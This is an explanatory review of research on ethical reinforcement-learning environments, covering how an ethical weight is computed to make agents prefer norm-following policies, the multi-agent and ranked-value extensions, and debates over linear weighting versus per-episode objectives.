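The 2021 paper splits the design of an ethical environment into two tasks. Reward specification turns a moral value into numbers, and ethical embedding combines those numbers with the agent's own rewards. The 2020 paper did both at once. Its penalty of 10 for throwing garbage at somebody marked the act as wrong, but also had to be large enough to deter the agent. The 2021 paper takes the specification as given and deals only with the embedding.

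The method is multi-objective because it keeps the rewards separate, as a vector (R0, RN, RE), until the embedding. A policy's long-run value is then also a vector, (V0, VN, VE), with one discounted total for each reward. An ethical policy has the highest attainable VN and the highest attainable VE. If it also has the highest V0 of any ethical policy, the authors call it ethical-optimal, and they want the agent to learn such a policy.

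This relaxes the 2020 definition in one respect. There, an aligned policy had to accumulate exactly zero penalties. Now it only needs the best attainable VN, which may be below zero. If an agent gets into a state where every action breaks some norm, a policy that incurs the smallest penalty can still count as ethical, so one such state no longer rules out the whole environment. (The bin directly behind another person still does, because no policy there has both the best VN and the best VE.)

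### Why a large enough weight exists

The authors show that one number is enough to weight both ethical rewards. The agent's reward becomes

R0 + w (RN + RE)

where w is the ethical weight. They prove that if an ethical policy exists, there is a w for which every policy that is best for the agent is also ethical-optimal.

The proof works by elimination. Take an ethical policy π and an unethical policy ρ that never randomises, and write Vₑ for VN + VE. In some state, ρ has a lower Vₑ than π, because π has the maximum of both parts everywhere. Even if ρ earns more individual reward, π overtakes it in that state once

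w > (V0(ρ) − V0(π)) / (Vₑ(π) − Vₑ(ρ))

A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so there are finitely many of these thresholds. If w is above the largest one, no unethical deterministic policy is optimal. A finite Markov decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy, so that policy must be ethical.

Random policies, which were a problem for Corollary 2 in the 2020 paper, are not a problem here. With a single learner, a policy that randomises is optimal only if every action it mixes is optimal, so it's enough to eliminate the deterministic policies.

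The argument holds only if one agent is learning, though. Each threshold is based on a comparison of fixed totals, and a second learning agent would shift those totals whenever it changed its policy. In the 2021 version of the public civility game, L therefore learns while R follows a fixed routine.

### Computing the weight

Checking every deterministic policy is impractical in all but the smallest environments, so the algorithm considers only the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. If you plot V0 + wVₑ against w, each policy is a straight line, and the best policy at any w is the one with the highest line. Policies whose line is never highest can be ignored. The algorithm computes the part of the hull for weights of the form (1, w, w), picks out the policies with the highest ethical total, and looks for a w at which these beat every other policy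 on the hull.

In the civility game, with the garbage directly in front of L and a penalty and a reward of 10 each, three policies are left:

| Policy | V0 | VN | VE | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Regimented | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0 | 2.40 | above 0.7 |

The unethical and regimented policies score equally when 4.67 − 10w = 2.27, which gives w = 0.24. The regimented and ethical policies score equally when 2.27 = 0.59 + 2.4w, which gives w = 0.7. The unweighted rewards of the 2020 paper correspond to w = 1, so for this position of the garbage, the hand-picked numbers were large enough to make the ethical policy score highest of the three.

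The authors suggest w = 0.71, and report that, with Q-learning, L learns to take the garbage to the bin. At 0.71 the ethical policy is worth 2.29 to the agent and the regimented one 2.27, so a small error in the agent's estimates could make it miss the praise. At w = 1 the gap would be 0.72. They also do this calculation only for the initial state, although their algorithm requires the inequality to hold in every state, a requirement that made a large difference for the rescue robot.

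### Back to several learners

The next papers covered what the 2021 paper had left out. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) returned to reward specification and formalised the step from a moral value to rewards. Another 2022 project, which became a chapter of Rodríguez Soto's thesis, applied the method outside the street setting, to an agent that surveys people while they play Pong. The agent's own goal is to get as much information as possible, and the moral value is respect.

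In 2023 the original three authors returned to several agents learning at once in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) spell out the strict conditions for that paper's guarantee in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*. Every agent must be able to observe the whole environment and must have a behaviour that is optimal whatever the others do. The keeper of the gated yard has no such behaviour, because the best choice between opening and shutting the gate depends on whether the walker comes.

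The later work also aims for less than the 2020 paper, which sought to make every Nash equilibrium ethically aligned. An ethical Markov game, as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues define it, needs at least one "best-ethical" equilibrium, in which all agents behave ethically and otherwise pursue their own goals as well as they can. The game may also have unethical equilibria, and the definition doesn't rule out that the agents learn one of those.

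The 2023 paper tested its method on an ethical version of Gathering, the apple game of Leibo and colleagues, with two agents on a grid of three cells by four. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues moved the game to a map of 16 by 32 with five agents, each of which sees only the area around it. Two of the agents are good at picking apples and three often fail. An agent loses 1 point per step until it has enough apples to survive. Agents can put apples in a donation box, losing 1 point when they do, and others can take them out. The moral value is beneficence. An agent that has enough apples gets an ethical reward of 0.7 for donating one, and an agent that takes an apple without needing it gets −1.

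Tables of values are useless at this size, so the researchers trained neural networks. They first trained the agents with an ethical weight of 10, to see what ethical behaviour looks like in this game, and then with a weight of 0. For each agent they calculated the weight at which the two outcomes are worth the same. For one of the good pickers, this meant solving

−164.65 + 15.33w = −125.33 − 0.28w

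which gives about 2.5. They took the highest such figure, added a little, and trained again with 2.6. If the agents had still behaved unethically, they would have repeated the calculation with the new results, but one round was enough. With a weight of 0, there was no simulation in which all five agents survived. With 2.6, all five survived every time, and the agents committed no unethical action in 1,000 simulations.

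In the public civility game, an agent lost more by acting ethically than the other agent gained. But here the good pickers lost about 32 and 13 points of their individual totals, while each of the poor pickers gained more than 170. The good pickers also did better at their own task with a weight of 2.6 than with 10. In theory both weights should lead to the same behaviour, so this difference probably comes from imperfect learning, and it supports the authors' preference for small weights.

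Networks of this kind may settle on a policy that isn't the best, so the weight is only an estimate with no guarantee that it will work, and the evidence for it comes from simulations. In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, also from 2025, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues replaced the initial training, which used a weight of 10, with a lexicographic method that improves the individual total only as far as the ethical total doesn't suffer. They then looked for the weight by binary search. Their version of Gathering has more than 10⁶⁴ states. They write that, since an ethical equilibrium exists, "we assume there must be an ethical weight" large enough to make agents prefer it, whereas the 2020 paper had presented much the same statement as a conclusion.

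All these methods find the ethical policy before the weight. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues argue, much as the thesis does, that the designer can't always simply install that policy, because somebody else may be training the agents.

### Several values in order

The other extension deals with several moral values at once, though again with only one learner. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, an earlier workshop paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), gives the proof and a worked example.

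The designer ranks the values, including the agent's own goal, which is treated as the value of "achievement" and may never come first. An ethical policy is the best one in dictionary order. It does as well as possible on the first value, then as well as possible on the second without giving up any of the first, and so on. The authors prove that in a finite environment some set of positive weights always reproduces this order. For two values, they use the 2021 argument. For more, they combine all but the top value into a single reward, which the previous step allows, and then weight the top value heavily enough to outrank that reward.

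Their example is a simulated car on a small grid. For achievement, the car gets 14 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step. It loses 10 for hitting a pedestrian (safety) and 10 for driving over a bump (comfort). Safety ranks above comfort, and comfort above achievement. A car that maximises only achievement earns 10 but hits bumps and sometimes pedestrians, while the ethical policy earns 6 and avoids both. The weights come from linear programming, a standard way of minimising a sum under linear constraints. The linear program minimises the ethical policy's total reward, on the condition that this policy beats every other policy on the hull.

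The result is 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, if the weights are in the order in which the authors define the rewards. Safety, the highest value, therefore gets the lowest weight. Hitting a bump lowers the car's reward by 7.5, and hitting a pedestrian lowers it by only 5.5. The car can avoid both on this map, but on a map where it had to choose, it would hit the pedestrian. The weights measure how much is needed to outweigh the incentive to violate each value in one particular environment, so they are a poor measure of how much each value matters.

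The linear program does not prevent this. The ethical policy never incurs a penalty, so its total is 6 whatever the weights for safety and comfort are, and there is nothing to minimise. Making the weight for safety ten times larger would not change that total, so the designer could and should do it.

The time needed to compute the hull limits the method. In a synthetic test environment with seven positions along each dimension, the whole calculation took about 6 seconds with four values and almost five hours with seven values, and nearly all of that time was spent computing the hull.

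### The dispute over linear weights

Peter Vamplew, a computer scientist at Federation University Australia, and his colleagues criticised linear weighting in 2018. Their objection, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report it, is that the agent's behaviour then depends heavily on the scale of its individual rewards. This is worst where an ethical requirement has no exceptions. A robot that somebody has sent to buy a thing should never steal it, however much it would save. (Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, have since proposed multi-objective methods as a tool for "pluralistic alignment".)

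The 2021 paper calculates the weight instead of guessing it. If L's individual rewards were ten times as large, the algorithm would return a weight just above 7 instead of 0.7. I think this meets the objection as long as nobody changes the rewards or the environment afterwards.

Another limitation of linear weights is that they can only produce policies on the convex hull. Suppose three policies have individual and ethical totals of (10, −10), (4, −5) and (0, 0). The first is best when the weight on the ethical total is below 1, and the third is best when it is above 1. The second policy, a compromise between them, is never best, so a designer can't get it by weighting. But Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors want the policy that puts ethics first, not a compromise, and that policy is always on the hull. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved this for any ranking of values in a finite environment.

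More recently, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) criticised the reliance on averages in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*. They name the 2021 method as the closest to their own but replace its linear weights. An agent that maximises an expected total can make up for a terrible episode with several good ones, but the good ones don't help whoever got hurt. They trained agents in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food, and compared several ways of discouraging it. One was a linear weight on a penalty of 10 per kill. Another, the Lagrangian method, adjusts the penalty during training until the average number of kills meets a target. In their own method, the agent scores each episode separately, and the points it earned in the game count for almost nothing if it killed more than one animal.

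They then picked agents with similar average returns and looked at about 2,400 episodes for each:

| Method | Average return | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode objective | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Linear weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The per-episode agent also sees its running totals, but an extra test suggests that the objective is responsible. When the researchers gave a linear agent the same totals, its worst episodes were about as bad as those of an ordinary linear agent with a similar return. All the results come from one game, with three training runs per setting.

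The figure of 2.20 is weak evidence about the 2021 method, however, because it comes from the lowest of the five weights that the researchers tried, 0.1. At that weight the agent loses 1 point for a kill but gains about 2.5, by Singh and colleagues' estimate, so it killed in 76% of its episodes. By these numbers, the weight would have to be above 0.25 for the penalty to exceed the gain from a typical kill, so the 2021 algorithm would never have returned 0.1. With the strictest weights, the linear agents came close to zero violations, with a return of about 31, and the strictest per-episode agent had the same return.

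If the target is zero, an average can't obscure bad episodes. The number of kills in an episode can't be negative, so an agent whose average is exactly zero has no kills in any episode (or at least the probability of an episode with kills is zero). The criticism applies to designers who tolerate some violations, but Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors tolerate none when it is possible to avoid them all.

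Agents that learn with neural networks usually get close to full compliance without reaching it, and then it matters whether the remaining violations are spread across many episodes or concentrated in a few. The 2021 definition also accepts unavoidable penalties, however unevenly they fall, as long as their expected total is as small as possible. It likewise considers only the expected total of praise. If a robot could either rescue one person for certain or take an even chance of rescuing three or nobody, and every rescue earned the same praise, the only ethical policy under this definition would be to gamble.
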